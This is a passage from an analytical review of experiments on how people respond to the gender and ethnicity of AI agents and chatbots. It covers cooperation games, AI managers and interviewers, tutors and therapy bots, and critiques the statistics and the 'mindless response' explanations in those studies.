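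Participants also cooperated most with female-labelled partners, at a rate of 58.6 per cent, compared with 39.7 per cent for male-labelled ones. The published percentages make it possible to work out why participants both cooperated most with female-labelled partners and exploited them more than they exploited male-labelled ones. The table shows what participants did with all the partners of each gender, human and AI combined. The last column counts only the partners whom participants expected to cooperate.

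| Partner's label | Cooperated with | Expected to cooperate | Exploited | Exploited, if expected to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 59% | 73% | 20% | 28% |
| Male | 40% | 40% | 11% | 28% |
| Non-binary or fluid | 50% | 66% | 22% | 34% |
| No gender | 49% | 61% | 19% | 31% |

Participants expected nearly three-quarters of the partners labelled female to cooperate, but fewer than half of those labelled male. When they did expect cooperation, they were equally likely to exploit male and female partners. Because they expected it from women more often, they both cooperated with women and exploited them more often. By this measure, partners with a non-binary label were more at risk of exploitation than women or men, although the difference was modest.

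Participants applied the stereotype that women cooperate and men do not. Bazazi and colleagues consider this expectation justified, since women do tend to cooperate more. In their own experiment, however, women cooperated in about 52 per cent of rounds and men in about 45 per cent, a gap of 7 points, whereas participants expected a gap of 33.

Participants cooperated with 55.0 per cent of the AI partners labelled female and 40.3 per cent of those labelled male, so a gender label on a bot makes a substantial difference. For human partners, the figures were 62.2 and 39.1 per cent. The gap was therefore about 15 points for AIs and 23 points for humans, but these estimates are too imprecise to show that the stereotype is weaker for machines.

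Participants also exploited AIs more than humans. They cooperated about equally often with AIs (47.8 per cent) and humans (50.7 per cent), but the motive to exploit accounted for 41.1 per cent of defections against AIs (about 21 per cent of all choices) and 29.9 per cent of defections against humans (about 15 per cent of all choices). This fits the earlier finding by Zhou and colleagues that people feel less bound by morality when dealing with agents. The motive to exploit was most common against female-labelled AIs.

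Bazazi and colleagues also write that participants exploited female-labelled AIs, and distrusted male-labelled AIs, more than humans with the same labels. The claim about distrust does not fit their results, in which participants distrusted male-labelled humans most often. The claim about female-labelled AIs has some support, because the drop in cooperation from 62.2 to 55.0 per cent was statistically significant (p = 0.038). But they made this comparison for four genders, and only this one was significant. If there were no real differences, at least one of four such tests would give a p-value this low by chance about one time in seven.

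Each person made eight of these choices, but the main tests treat every choice as if it came from a different person, and the article describes no adjustment for this. The eight choices are not independent, since some people cooperate with nearly everybody and others with nearly nobody. This does little damage to the comparison between female and male labels. Everyone met both, so a habitual cooperator adds equally to both totals, and ignoring this probably makes the test too cautious. The comparison between women and men as players is less secure, because the 223 women made nearly 1,800 choices, and treating these as coming from 1,800 separate women makes the result look more certain than it is.

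Bazazi and colleagues also ran simulations in which they shuffled people's choices and predictions, and these gave very small p-values. But the simulations test whether people's choices are related to their predictions, which is hardly in doubt, and not whether a partner's gender matters.

This may not be a mindless response in Nass's sense. The researchers told participants that the bots had learned to play by watching humans and by playing each other, and that each bot then had to identify with a gender "based on their experience with the game". Someone who believed this could reasonably infer that a "female" bot had picked up the habits of women players. That person may be relying on an exaggerated stereotype about women, but they have a reason for applying it to the bot. Users of a voice assistant have no such reason, because the company's choice of voice has no connection with how the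 software behaves. The labels were also conspicuous and changed every round, which may have led participants to think about gender more than they otherwise would.

### Managers with and without faces

Han, Cui and Yasseri found a different pattern when an agent had some authority over participants. In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), participants worked together online to identify a robber in a visual puzzle. An AI manager then gave an extra 50 pence to the supposedly best player, whom it actually chose at random. Participants rated the manager before and after the decision on fairness, trustworthiness, competence, leadership and their willingness to work with it.

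In the first experiment, 1,157 people read a short description of the manager that called it "she", "he" or just "the manager", and presented it as either capable or hesitant. The pronoun made no significant difference to any rating. Ratings depended most on whether people had won. Those who lost rated the manager more favorably if it had been described as capable.

In the second experiment, 1,348 people saw a face but no description. Han and colleagues made the faces using a method called reverse correlation. They covered a basic face with random visual noise, asked other people to pick the version that looked more like, for example, a competent woman, and averaged the chosen images over many trials. Participants rated managers with feminine-looking faces as more competent and trustworthy than those with masculine-looking faces. The difference appeared mainly among people who had won the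 bonus.

This is the reverse of the old stereotype that men are more competent. It also conflicts with an earlier study by Cui and Yasseri, cited by Han and colleagues, in which people judged female AI managers more harshly than male ones after an unfavourable decision. There is only thin evidence that faces bring out gender bias, let alone that the direction of the bias depends on the situation.

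Perceived gender had a tiny effect, accounting for less than 1 per cent of the variation in ratings of competence and trust, while winning or losing accounted for about 6 or 7 per cent. The first experiment was only large enough to reliably detect effects of about 1.4 per cent or more. It could easily have missed an effect of pronouns as large as the effect of faces, so the contrast between text and faces may not be real.

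It is also unclear whether the manager's perceived gender affected participants' liking and trust, or the reverse. Participants disagreed about the gender of the faces, and some saw the "male" face as rather feminine, so Han and colleagues grouped them by the gender they perceived instead of the face they had been randomly assigned. Participants reported that perception at the end, when they already knew the manager's decision. Liking and trusting the manager might have led someone to see a softer, more feminine face. Comparing the faces as assigned would have avoided this problem.

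### Agents with no assigned gender

Designers can leave out gendered names, voices and faces, as they do in most text chatbots, but people may still attribute a gender to the agent. Wong and Kim, cited by Bazazi and colleagues, found that people typically see ChatGPT as male, but see it as female when the researchers emphasise abilities such as giving emotional support. Both results fit the stereotypes that men are knowledgeable and women are sympathetic.

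Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *A Cracked Mirror*, studied the gender that people perceive in the writing itself. In October 2026, 1,060 American adults, who knew their partner was an AI, each had five three-minute text chats with one of three recent language models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5). Before each chat, the researchers instructed the model to write in a style on a scale from "very masculine" (0) to "very feminine" (6), and afterwards participants rated it on the same scale.

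The ratings followed the instructions, though less strongly at the extremes. This is partly because the scale stops at "very masculine", so any disagreement there can only pull the average towards the middle. When the instruction was to be "neither masculine nor feminine", the average rating was 2.73, slightly on the masculine side of the midpoint of 3.

Fadaei and colleagues note that this result agrees with earlier reports of a male default, but that a model instructed to be neutral is not the same as one with no instructions about gender. The result may arise because models instructed to be neutral still write in a slightly masculine way, or because readers take neutral writing for a man's. Women rated the neutral chats as more masculine than men did, which gives some support to the second explanation, although the difference was only just significant (p = 0.047).

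Models instructed to be feminine wrote longer messages and used words such as "aww" and "sweetie", while those instructed to be masculine were brief and direct. One participant compared a masculine-style chatbot to a "gym bro". Another rated a model with very feminine instructions as a little masculine, because it knew about mixed martial arts and so reminded them of men in their own family. The models with masculine instructions seemed most masculine when talking about sport and least masculine when talking about relationships.

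Some participants noticed themselves stereotyping. One gave football as a sign of masculinity and then wrote, "then again, I watched a football game yesterday too and I'm a woman". She was paying attention to the gender category, which is the opposite of what Langer called mindlessness, but the researchers may have prompted this by asking for a rating and an explanation after every chat. The experiment therefore cannot show how often people think about a chatbot's gender when nobody asks, or whether it changes how they treat the chatbot.

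In some languages, such as Japanese, which has several words for "I", an agent can hardly talk about itself without giving a clue to its gender. In *Silver-Tongued and Sundry* (2024), people perceived ChatGPT as feminine when it called itself *atashi* and as masculine when it used *boku* or *ore*. When it used the more neutral *watashi*, people most often perceived no clear gender if the word was written with a Chinese character, but perceived ChatGPT as more feminine if the word was spelled phonetically. An English-speaking designer who thinks of "I" as a general cue to humanity would not expect it to affect perceived gender too.

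Urdu verbs change with the speaker's gender, and this led to the clearest case of a chatbot's gender affecting what someone did. In *Designing Around Stigma*, Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues (2026) built a WhatsApp chatbot to answer questions about menstrual health and gave it to 13 young women in Pakistan for two weeks. They had not given the chatbot a gender, but its underlying model, GPT-4o, used the feminine form *karungi* for "I will do".

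One woman had been reluctant to ask personal questions because she did not know the chatbot's gender. After seeing the feminine verb, she said, "I found out that it was a female. Then I started questioning." Shahnawaz and colleagues connect this with Islamic norms that discourage unnecessary contact between women and unrelated men, and with many Pakistani women's preference for female gynaecologists.

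This social response determined whether she asked about her health at all. She was aware of it and gave the reason herself, unlike a student who marks down a female-voiced tutor without knowing why, so she may well endorse it. Her words also suggest that she believed the chatbot had a gender, which would make her response closer to anthropomorphism than to a mindless response. If she learned that the feminine verb was an accident of the model's training, she might feel uneasy again, or she might decide that a program with no gender is also safe to talk to.

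Shahnawaz and colleagues write that the chatbot's perceived femininity built trust for some users, but only this woman described such an effect. One other participant thought of the chatbot as having a gender. Several called it a machine, a robot or an AI, and users commonly valued it because they could ask questions without facing a relative or a doctor. One of those who called it a machine cared instead about the gender of the researchers who might read her messages. She told the woman interviewing her that she would have adjusted her questions depending on who would see them.

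## Do users favour agents that seem to share their ethnicity?

A female voice can prompt the same stereotype in everyone who hears it. An agent's apparent ethnicity may also affect some users differently from others, because an agent with a Korean face, for example, resembles only some of them. Nass and Moon wrote of people "ethnically identifying with computer agents".

Nass, Isbister and Lee described an experiment on this question in *Truth is beauty* (2000), a book chapter on embodied agents (conversational agents with a face or body). Participants considered choice dilemmas, short stories about somebody who must choose between a safe option and a riskier one that might turn out better. An on-screen agent with either a Korean or a white face gave its opinion, so some participants dealt with an agent of their own ethnicity and others did not.

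Participants trusted an agent more when it seemed to share their ethnicity, found it more attractive, thought it gave better advice and conformed more to that advice. Of these effects, conformity matters most for users. Liking a familiar face does little harm, but someone who follows advice because of the face may make a worse decision, since the face has no bearing on whether the advice is sound.

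### Similarity and group membership

One explanation is similarity attraction, the tendency to prefer people who resemble oneself. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) tested this with 48 people and computers that had dominant or submissive personalities, and concluded that people respond to a computer's personality as they would to a similar human one. In recent experiments by Castiello and colleagues, people felt more affinity with a language model that shared their traits, which also suggests similarity attraction.

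Responses to an agent's personality are easier to make sense of than responses to its ethnicity, though. A program that gives orders and never hedges does behave like a dominant person, so a user who likes it is reacting to something it does. People belong to an ethnic group through descent, and usually through a shared history and customs. An agent has no ancestors and did not grow up anywhere. Its designer can change its apparent ethnicity by swapping its picture, without changing how the software works.

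The other explanation is in-group identification. According to social identity theory, which the psychologist Henri Tajfel introduced, people sort themselves and others into groups and favour their own. *Skin-Deep Bias* (Lau, Stark and colleagues, 2026) points out that Tajfel's experiments produced this favouritism even when the groups were arbitrary. If a meaningless shared label is enough, users may favour an agent that seems to share their ethnicity even though it has no real ancestry.

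Favouring one's own group usually makes sense because its members can return the favour. *Recognizing and Relating to the Race/Ethnicity and Gender of Animated Pedagogical Agents* (Zhao, Mayer and colleagues, 2023) discusses the alliance hypothesis, which holds that people use race as a rough visual clue to who is on whose side. In a 2001 experiment by Kurzban and colleagues, people sorted strangers by race much less when they could see another sign of which side each person was on, though they still sorted them by gender. If people apply the same habit to agents, an agent's ethnicity should matter less when something else makes clear whose side it is on.

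A user may also prefer a matching agent for the more ordinary reason that its face may be weak evidence of whom the designers had in mind. A company that gives its health adviser a Black face, for example, may have built the rest of the program with Black patients in mind. A user who relied on this evidence could explain why and would probably endorse doing so. None of the experiments below rules out this explanation entirely, though it is hard to see how it could lead anyone to share money with a program.

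### Preference, stereotype and suspicion

An agent's ethnicity can affect users' responses in at least three ways, which researchers often treat as the same phenomenon. Users may prefer their own group, hold a favourable or unfavourable stereotype about another group, or suspect that an agent from another group will treat them unfairly.

If users simply prefer their own group, Black users will rate a Black financial adviser higher than a white one, and white users will do the reverse. If everyone has instead absorbed a stereotype that white people are better with money, both groups will rate the white adviser higher. An experiment with only white users cannot distinguish between these explanations, because white users would rate the white adviser higher in either case.

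Suspicion is a belief about how the agent will treat the user, not how good the agent is. A Black user might think a white adviser is competent and pleasant but still expect it to offer them worse terms. That expectation may come from experience of discrimination, and the user need not prefer Black advisers to have it.

*Effects of Rhetorical Strategies and Skin Tones on Agent Persuasiveness* (Mahmood and Huang, 2022) cites an experiment in which medical students behaved more empathetically towards a virtual patient with light skin than towards one with darker skin. The reason is unclear. White students may have felt more for a patient of their own group, or students of every background may have taken a Black patient's complaint less seriously. The distinction matters to medical schools because recruiting more Black students would help much more with the first problem than with the second.

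### Which agents people choose

Cowell and Stanney reported in *Embodiment and Interaction Design Guidelines for Designing Credible, Trustworthy Embodied Conversational Agents* (2003) that users generally preferred a young character of their own ethnicity, but had no significant preference about its gender. When Moreno and Flowerday (2006) let students choose an on-screen tutor for a science lesson, students of colour chose one of their own ethnicity more often than white students did.

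White students may not care about a match, or they may have less reason to seek one. A white student who has nearly always had white teachers may not notice that a tutor is white, while a Black student may rarely have had a Black teacher. Similarity attraction does not obviously explain the difference, because a white tutor is as similar to a white student as a Black tutor is to a Black student.

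*Exploring the Effects of User-Agent and User-Designer Similarity in Virtual Human Design* (2024), a larger study of college students, found a preference among white students too. Students selected their favourite male appearance for a virtual human meant to promote mental health, then said what ethnicity they thought it was. Of the 202 white students, 53.5 per cent chose an appearance they saw as matching their own ethnicity, as did 55.3 per cent of the 217 Asian students but only 33 per cent of the 100 Latin American students.

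White faces might have been popular with everybody, so these percentages alone do not show a preference for a match. But if each face counted as one ethnicity, at most 45 per cent of Asian students can have chosen a white face, compared with 53.5 per cent of white students, a gap of at least eight percentage points. Some of this gap may come from the labelling, because a student who likes an ambiguous face may be more likely to see it as belonging to their own group.

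A simpler explanation for the low figure for Latin American students may be that people often cannot tell when an agent is supposed to be Latin American. Zhao and colleagues showed silent three-second clips of animated tutors to 168 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, split into two groups. One group saw 37 realistic characters and the other saw 36 cartoonish ones. For each clip, the students chose the character's ethnicity from five options and rated how much they liked the character on a seven-point scale. The table combines the two groups.

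| Intended ethnicity of the agent | Identified as intended | Average likability | Students of that ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 93% | 4.09 | 57 |
| Black | 91% | 4.59 | 10 |
| Asian | 55% | 4.52 | 42 |
| Indian | 38% | 4.58 | 7 |
| Hispanic | 23% | 4.39 | 50 |

Students identified the Hispanic characters correctly barely more often than the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five options. They identified the Asian characters correctly 71 per cent of the time in the realistic style and 42 per cent in the cartoonish one. An experimenter who assigns "matching" agents to Hispanic users without checking how they perceive them may be giving most of them agents they don't see as Hispanic. The clips gave no name, voice or accent, any of which would probably help.

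Zhao and colleagues could not test whether students preferred characters of their own ethnicity, because some ethnic groups had too few students. The average ratings suggest that this preference did not dominate. If it had, characters from the students' largest ethnic groups should have scored highest. Instead, the students liked Black and Indian characters most, although only 17 students were Black or Indian, and white characters least, although white students were the largest group. The students also rated the white characters as least humanlike, and less humanlike characters tended to be less popular, so the white characters may have scored lower because they were less well made.

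### Voices and accents

Most of these studies vary only a picture. In the TutorBot experiment, American students gave lower ratings to a tutor with a Spanish accent, which could reflect a preference for their own group, a stereotype about foreigners or the quality of the synthetic voice. *Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* (2024), a paper on text-to-speech voices, mentions a study of healthcare robots in which people thought better of robots with accents like their own.

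The same paper describes an experiment by Nass and Brave that used agents with typical white Australian and Korean faces. Participants trusted an agent less when its voice and words did not fit its face. This effect is separate from whether the agent matches the user. A company that changes an assistant's face to suit a customer but keeps the same voice could lose trust because the two clash, even if the new face gains some.

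### Therapy and money

Liao, He and He (2020), in *Racial mirroring effects on human-agent interaction in psychotherapeutic conversations*, tested racial matching in therapy, where trust matters a good deal. They built a chatbot with personas of different races, shown with strong visual cues, and randomly assigned 212 people to a persona of their own race, a persona of another race or a control group. Matching affected how close people felt to the agent, how satisfied they were, how comfortable they were disclosing things, whether they wanted to continue and what relationship they expected to have with the agent in future.

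Later accounts agree that people felt closer to an agent of their own race and were more satisfied with it. *Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* reports that this preference was strongest among African American participants, which resembles the pattern among Moreno and Flowerday's students. But the accounts contradict each other about disclosure. The same paper reports that people were less comfortable disclosing things to an agent of another race, whereas Mahmood and Huang write that people were eager to disclose more to such an agent.

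Ethnic matching could plausibly lead users to disclose more or less. People often confide in those they feel close to, but they may prefer to discuss a family quarrel or a drinking problem with somebody outside their own community. Some of the women in Pakistan, for example, valued a chatbot because it was not a relative. If Mahmood and Huang's account is right, matching could make a therapy agent more pleasant to talk to but lead clients to tell it less, and satisfaction scores would not reveal the problem.

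People asked how close they feel to a picture may say what they think they ought to feel. In *Using Virtual Confederates to Research Intergroup Bias and Conflict*, De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch instead studied what people did with money. At a business school of the University of Southern California, 184 people played the dictator game with an on-screen character of the same or a different ethnicity. Some believed that another participant controlled the character, and others that a program did.

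People offered more to characters of their own ethnicity, and more to those they thought were human. The two effects seemed to be additive, with no sign that ethnicity mattered less when the character was a program. The lower offers to programs are consistent with the meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues. The effect of ethnicity is harder to justify, because giving more to a program with a matching face doesn't benefit anyone of the user's own ethnicity, whereas giving more to a person at least does.

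De Melo and colleagues then tested whether shared ethnicity could lead people to favour programs over humans. In a game with two teams of three, each participant had 30 lottery tickets to keep or put into one of two shared funds. Tickets in the team's fund were multiplied by 2.5 and split among its three members, while tickets in the general fund were multiplied by four and split among all six players. Each ticket contributed therefore returned about 0.83 of a ticket to the participant from the team's fund or 0.67 from the general fund, so the selfish choice was to keep everything. The researchers measured bias as how much more people gave to their team's fund than to the general fund.

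In an experiment with 116 people that did not mention ethnicity, participants favoured their own team, except when their teammates were programs and their opponents were human, where they showed no preference. In another experiment, 47 people recruited online were each given a team of programs that seemed to share their ethnicity, facing a team of humans. Participants favoured the programs when the humans were of another ethnicity, but showed no preference when the humans also shared their ethnicity.

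De Melo and colleagues conclude that people add social categories together, so that a shared team and a shared ethnicity can outweigh a shared humanity. If this is right, it is the most troubling result in this area. But each version of the last experiment had only about two dozen people, and finding a significant preference in one group but not in the other does not establish that the groups differed. De Melo and colleagues also do not give the amounts in any of the three experiments, so it is unclear how large the effect of a matching face was.

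### Darker skin and more compliance

Mahmood and Huang expected people to favour agents with light skin. They asked 59 people in the United States to imagine surviving a plane crash in the New Mexico desert and to rank nine items by usefulness. A virtual agent with light or dark skin then argued for a different ranking, one item at a time, and participants could revise their rankings. The agent spoke either like an expert, fluently and with detailed reasons, or like a novice, with long pauses and phrases such as "I suppose".

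Participants moved items a total of 3.8 places towards the agent's ranking when the agent had dark skin, compared with 2.5 when it did not (p = 0.036). Their final rankings were also slightly closer to the dark-skinned agent's, but this difference just missed significance (p = 0.052). Skin tone made no significant difference to how persuasive, intelligent, dominant or likeable participants thought the agent was. Expert speech had a larger effect, increasing the total movement from 1.8 places to 4.2 and improving all four ratings.

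The study did not test ethnic matching. Thirty-four participants were Asian and seven were Hispanic, so for most participants neither agent was an obvious match. Only seven participants were African American, too few for any preference of theirs to affect the averages much.

Mahmood and Huang suggest several explanations. The agents seemed very machinelike, which may have kept racial bias from arising, although that would explain an absence of bias better than a reversal. Participants may also have been overcompensating, agreeing with a Black agent to avoid appearing racist. One participant said the result would have been different in 2019, before the events of 2020 in the United States. Overcompensation would be hard to reconcile with the idea of a mindless response, because somebody who takes care not to appear racist towards a picture is paying close attention to race. They may still be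 forgetting, though, that the agent cannot be offended.

Other studies have found similar reversals. Zhao and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Davis and colleagues in which people bargained with a sales bot over the price of temporary housing, and thought Black bots more competent and more humanlike than white or Asian ones. Mahmood and Huang cite a study in which students learned better from Black expert tutors than from white ones who said the same words, perhaps because a Black expert on a screen was unusual enough to hold their attention. These results look more like a shared response to Black agents, whether from goodwill, novelty or a wish to appear unprejudiced, than like the older finding that people trust their own group.

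### The AI job interviewer

The agents discussed so far all followed scripts or were much cruder than current systems. Lau and colleagues knew of no earlier study of job interviews with generative agents that respond in real time, so they ran one in July 2025. They analysed results from 215 people in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, all of whom identified as Black or white and as men or women. Participants imagined applying for a customer support job at a technology company.

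The photorealistic interviewer appeared in what looked like a video call, greeted applicants by name and asked follow-up questions, using the language model GPT-4o-mini. It had four versions, all professionally dressed: a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. Random assignment gave roughly a quarter of applicants an interviewer who matched them in both race and sex, a quarter in race only, a quarter in sex only and a quarter in neither. About 95 per cent of applicants identified the interviewer's race and sex as intended.

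The interview lasted about three minutes and covered four questions, such as how the applicant would handle a frustrated customer. Applicants then rated how much they trusted the interviewer. Next, they watched a video in which the same interviewer rejected them, using words the researchers had written in advance and kept the same for everyone. After the video, they rated how fair the outcome was and said whether they thought their ethnicity had influenced how the interviewer treated them.

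Matching made no difference to trust, which averaged about 5.5 out of seven in every group. But applicants suspected ethnic bias more when the interviewer was of another race, averaging 2.19 out of five compared with 1.82 (p = 0.027). Both averages are below the midpoint of three, so a mismatch made applicants disagree less firmly that their ethnicity had played a part. The difference is about 0.3 standard deviations, with a margin of error nearly as large.

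The fairness ratings followed a stranger pattern. Applicants who shared both race and sex with the interviewer rated the outcome's fairness at 2.92 out of five, and those who shared neither rated it at 2.90, but ratings were lower among those who shared only race (2.62) or only sex (2.64). Averaged over applicants who did and did not share the interviewer's sex, racial mismatch had no effect on fairness, although Lau and colleagues sometimes write as if it did. Applicants could therefore be more suspicious of ethnic bias without finding the outcome any less fair.

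Neither similarity attraction nor in-group favouritism predicts that an interviewer who shares neither characteristic with the applicant will seem as fair as one who shares both. Lau and colleagues suggest that mixed cues invite more scrutiny. This may be right, but the result may also be due to chance. Their main analyses of matching include 24 statistical tests, and they don't report adjusting for the number. About one would be significant by chance alone. Four were, with p-values between 0.027 and 0.038, so they are probably not all due to chance, but any one of them could easily be. Lau and colleagues also measured whether applicants thought the procedure, as opposed to the outcome, was fair, but their results section does not cover this.

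Another of the four significant results came from webcam eye tracking of 152 applicants. When the interviewer was of another race, applicants kept a steadier gaze on its face, with longer looks and smaller eye movements between them. Lau and colleagues tentatively interpreted this as vigilance. But people also look differently at faces of other races when they have no reason to be vigilant, and eye trackers can be less accurate for some ethnic groups than for others.

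The contrast between trust and suspicion must also be interpreted carefully, because applicants rated trust before the rejection and bias after it. A mismatch might also have lowered trust after the rejection, but the researchers did not ask about it again. Since nobody got the job, the experiment cannot show that rejection caused the suspicion. Successful applicants might have been just as ready to think their ethnicity had affected the decision, perhaps in their favour.

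Applicants also preferred the Black interviewers in some respects, as in the other recent studies. They trusted the Black interviewers' competence more (5.64 compared with 5.28 out of seven) and were more willing to have another AI interview after meeting one. The study had about as many Black applicants as white ones, spread evenly across the interviewers, so a simple preference for one's own group would have cancelled out. However, each combination of race and sex had only one face, and the two Black faces may just have seemed friendlier. Lau and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Biswas and colleagues, which used pre-recorded interviewers and found no overall effect of the interviewer's race or gender.

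The published results for mismatched pairs in this experiment combine Black applicants who had a white interviewer with white applicants who had a Black one. Lau and colleagues cite evidence that employers call back Black applicants less often than equally qualified white ones. A Black applicant who suspects a white interviewer may be drawing on this history, which would be reasonable if the interviewer were a person. A white applicant has less history of this kind to justify suspecting a Black interviewer. If most of the extra suspicion came from Black applicants, past discrimination would be the more likely explanation, while equal suspicion from both groups would suggest a more general distrust of other groups. Under either explanation, applicants would be judging the software by its face, even though it worked the same way behind all four faces.

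## Are users unaware of these responses?

The job applicants who suspected ethnic bias knew they did, since they reported it on a questionnaire. But Nass and Moon thought that people usually neither intended nor noticed their social responses to computers. If they were right, users can do little to protect themselves, because people don't correct biases they don't know they have. Much of the evidence for this view comes from what participants told experimenters afterwards.

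### The argument from denial

The argument that users are unaware of these responses starts from experiments in which people applied social rules to computers. When asked, the participants insisted they would never respond socially to a computer. They were educated and used to computers, so they can hardly have thought the machines were human. They also said they had not been thinking of a programmer. Nass and Moon concluded that the participants had responded mindlessly, out of habit and without applying what they knew.

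Johnson and Gardner (2007), in *The Media Equation and team formation*, consider three explanations for these responses. People may believe that computers are essentially human, they may treat the computer as a proxy for whoever made it, or they may be responding mindlessly. Johnson and Gardner find little support for the first two and so settle on the third, but they don't consider that people may be pretending or doing what they think the experimenter wants. Paul Dourish, a researcher at Apple, raised a similar doubt in a 1990s review of Reeves and Nass's book. He accepted the results but questioned whether they supported the conclusion.

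The argument also assumes that the social responses were real. Since the politeness result failed to replicate, some people who denied being polite to a computer may have been right.

People who deny a real effect may be unaware of it, because people are often wrong about why they made a judgement. In a well-known example described by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right more than three times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nass and Yen report in *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop* that participants who had listened to computers with male or female voices similarly denied that the voice's gender had mattered.

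A voice can change a group's average rating without influencing everyone in the group. Suppose one listener in four rates a tutor two points lower when it has a female voice, and the rest ignore the voice. The average rating will be half a point lower for the female voice, but if all the listeners deny being influenced, three-quarters of them will be right.

Others may know about the response and hide it. *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact* (2025), a study of gender stereotypes about people, compared direct questions with a more discreet method. Participants saw five statements, one of them a stereotype, and reported only how many they agreed with, so the researchers could not tell whether any particular person agreed with the stereotype. This method revealed more bias than direct questions did. Presumably some people who deny a stereotype when asked directly know that they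 hold it. Someone who has been polite to a desktop computer has a different reason to deny it, since admitting it might make them look silly.

The argument also uses participants' reports inconsistently. It discounts their reports that they did not respond socially, but relies on their reports that they were not thinking of a programmer. The best defence is that these are different kinds of report, since people may be fairly good at saying what was on their mind but poor at saying what caused a judgement, as the shoppers were. This is reasonable, but a participant's denial that the voice mattered is also a report about a cause, so by the same reasoning it is weak evidence either way. The evidence that the voice had an effect has to come entirely from the comparison between groups.

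### The person behind the machine

According to the proxy explanation, users are responding to the programmer. If so, they are not confused, and when they praise a program they are praising somebody's work. Sundar and Nass tested this explanation in 2000 by comparing people who thought they were dealing with a computer with people who thought they were dealing with a person, such as the programmer, through the computer. The two groups behaved differently. Johnson and Gardner consider this strong evidence against the proxy explanation, which implies that the groups should have behaved the same.

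That conclusion seems premature. A reader may keep a novel's author in mind throughout, but would still behave differently when talking to the author. Likewise, treating a program as a person's work is different from talking to that person live. The result does rule out the idea that people don't distinguish between the program and the person. It is also a problem for the mindlessness account, because it shows that people's beliefs about what they are dealing with affect their behavior.

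Shechtman and Horowitz also found this in *Media Inequality in Conversation* (2003). Their participants had a text conversation with a computer that gave scripted replies, and those who thought the replies came from a person in the next room did much more to establish a relationship than the others did. Johnson and Gardner describe similar results from other experiments. In most of them, people responded to a computer in the same way as to a person, but less strongly. In an experiment by Morkes and colleagues, for example, people made as many jokes to a supposed computer as to a supposed person and found it equally likeable, but they showed less mirth and made fewer sociable remarks.

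Johnson and Gardner's other argument is better. In experiments with more than one computer, participants treated the computers differently even though they said they thought the same person had written all the programs. If they had been responding to the programmer, they should have treated the computers alike.

However, a user may respond to a person other than the programmer. The computers in the original tutoring experiment played recordings of real people, so a listener could have been judging the recorded woman. Synthetic voices make this less likely. Companies may also keep conversations with current chatbots, and their staff may read them. The woman in Pakistan who would have changed her questions depending on who saw them was responding, with good reason, to the people behind the machine.

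Users can also distinguish a character from its maker. Nass and Yen describe a redesigned version of Clippy, the animated paper clip that gave unwanted help in Microsoft Office. When users said a suggestion was unhelpful, the new Clippy announced that it was angry and proposed complaining to Microsoft. The joke depends on users seeing Clippy as an ally against Microsoft rather than as its representative.

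### Belief and pretence

Johnson and Gardner treat the belief that a computer is human as a sign of ignorance or a psychological problem, and it is easy to show that few students hold it. But people can hold more modest beliefs. Rubo and Neumann (2025), in *Are artificial agents perceived similarly to humans?*, note that people commonly think artificial agents can make choices, recognise others and remember things, though they rarely think agents can feel anything. A user who thinks a chatbot remembers last week's conversation may be right. If they then refer back to it as they would with a friend, they are acting on a belief about the software and need not be responding automatically.

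This makes it hard to measure conscious belief with a single question. In *The Right Kind of Human-Like*, Ischen, Wang and Smit (2026) used responses from 373 participants to develop measures of how humanlike people find text chatbots. They used both direct questions and indirect measures, which separate the capacities to feel, communicate, choose and think, as well as personality traits such as warmth. They conclude that researchers need both kinds, because direct questions are about what the agent is, while indirect measures are about how people relate to it.

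Kim and Sundar (2012) used a similar contrast in *Anthropomorphism of computers* to ask whether anthropomorphism is mindful or mindless. They compared direct judgements of how humanlike a website was with ratings on words such as "friendly" and "sociable", which people can apply without deciding whether the thing is human. They took the results to favour the mindless account. But a high rating on such words doesn't show that somebody has unconsciously treated a website as a person, because people also call a café or a piece of software friendly when they mean only that it is pleasant and easy to use.

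Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer (2023) proposed another explanation in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*. They argue that people understand a social robot much as they understand a puppet or an actor playing Hamlet. People engage with the character while knowing that the robot in front of them is an object depicting it. A child can talk to a puppet and then ask who is working it, with no sense of contradiction. On this account, users who greet a robot are neither mistaken nor mindless. In a reply published with the article, Byron Reeves argued that people treat social robots as real social agents and don't need the idea of a depiction to do so.

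The depiction account explains why people who behave socially to a machine can honestly say that they know it is one. It suits good-night wishes, jokes and small talk well, but it is less convincing for the laptop user, who wants to know why the wireless connection keeps failing and has no use for a character. A theatre audience may find a male actor more believable as a mechanic, but they wouldn't repair a car on his advice. People who use a stereotype about the character to judge whether real information is correct are making a mistake that pretence doesn't explain.

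People can also usually report when they are pretending. Reeves and Nass's participants said they had not been playing along, although somebody absorbed in a film might say the same. A better test would be to make wrong answers cost participants money. If people treat an agent socially only as a kind of game, they should do so less when money is at risk.

### What the experimenter expects

Participants in an experiment often guess its purpose and behave accordingly, a problem psychologists call demand characteristics. The politeness experiment was vulnerable to this because the computer kept praising its own teaching and then asked participants for their opinion. They may have been cooperating with the researchers rather than being polite to the computer.

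The risk that participants will guess a study's purpose varies with the design. A participant who hears only one tutor voice has little reason to guess that the study concerns gender, let alone which way the ratings should go. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment by Bazazi and colleagues, participants could easily have guessed the purpose from the gender labels.

Rubo and Neumann explain how deception complicates studies that compare responses to people and programs. To make the comparison fair, researchers often have everybody interact with the same program and tell half of them that a human controls it. Nineteen of the 20 studies in one recent meta-analysis did this. If participants don't believe the story, both groups know they are dealing with a program and will behave alike. The result then looks like support for CASA, although nobody was treating a program as a person. Some participants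 who don't believe the story may also give the answers they think the researchers want, especially on questionnaires. This could explain why people in such studies report a stronger sense of being with somebody when told a human is in control, but act much the same.

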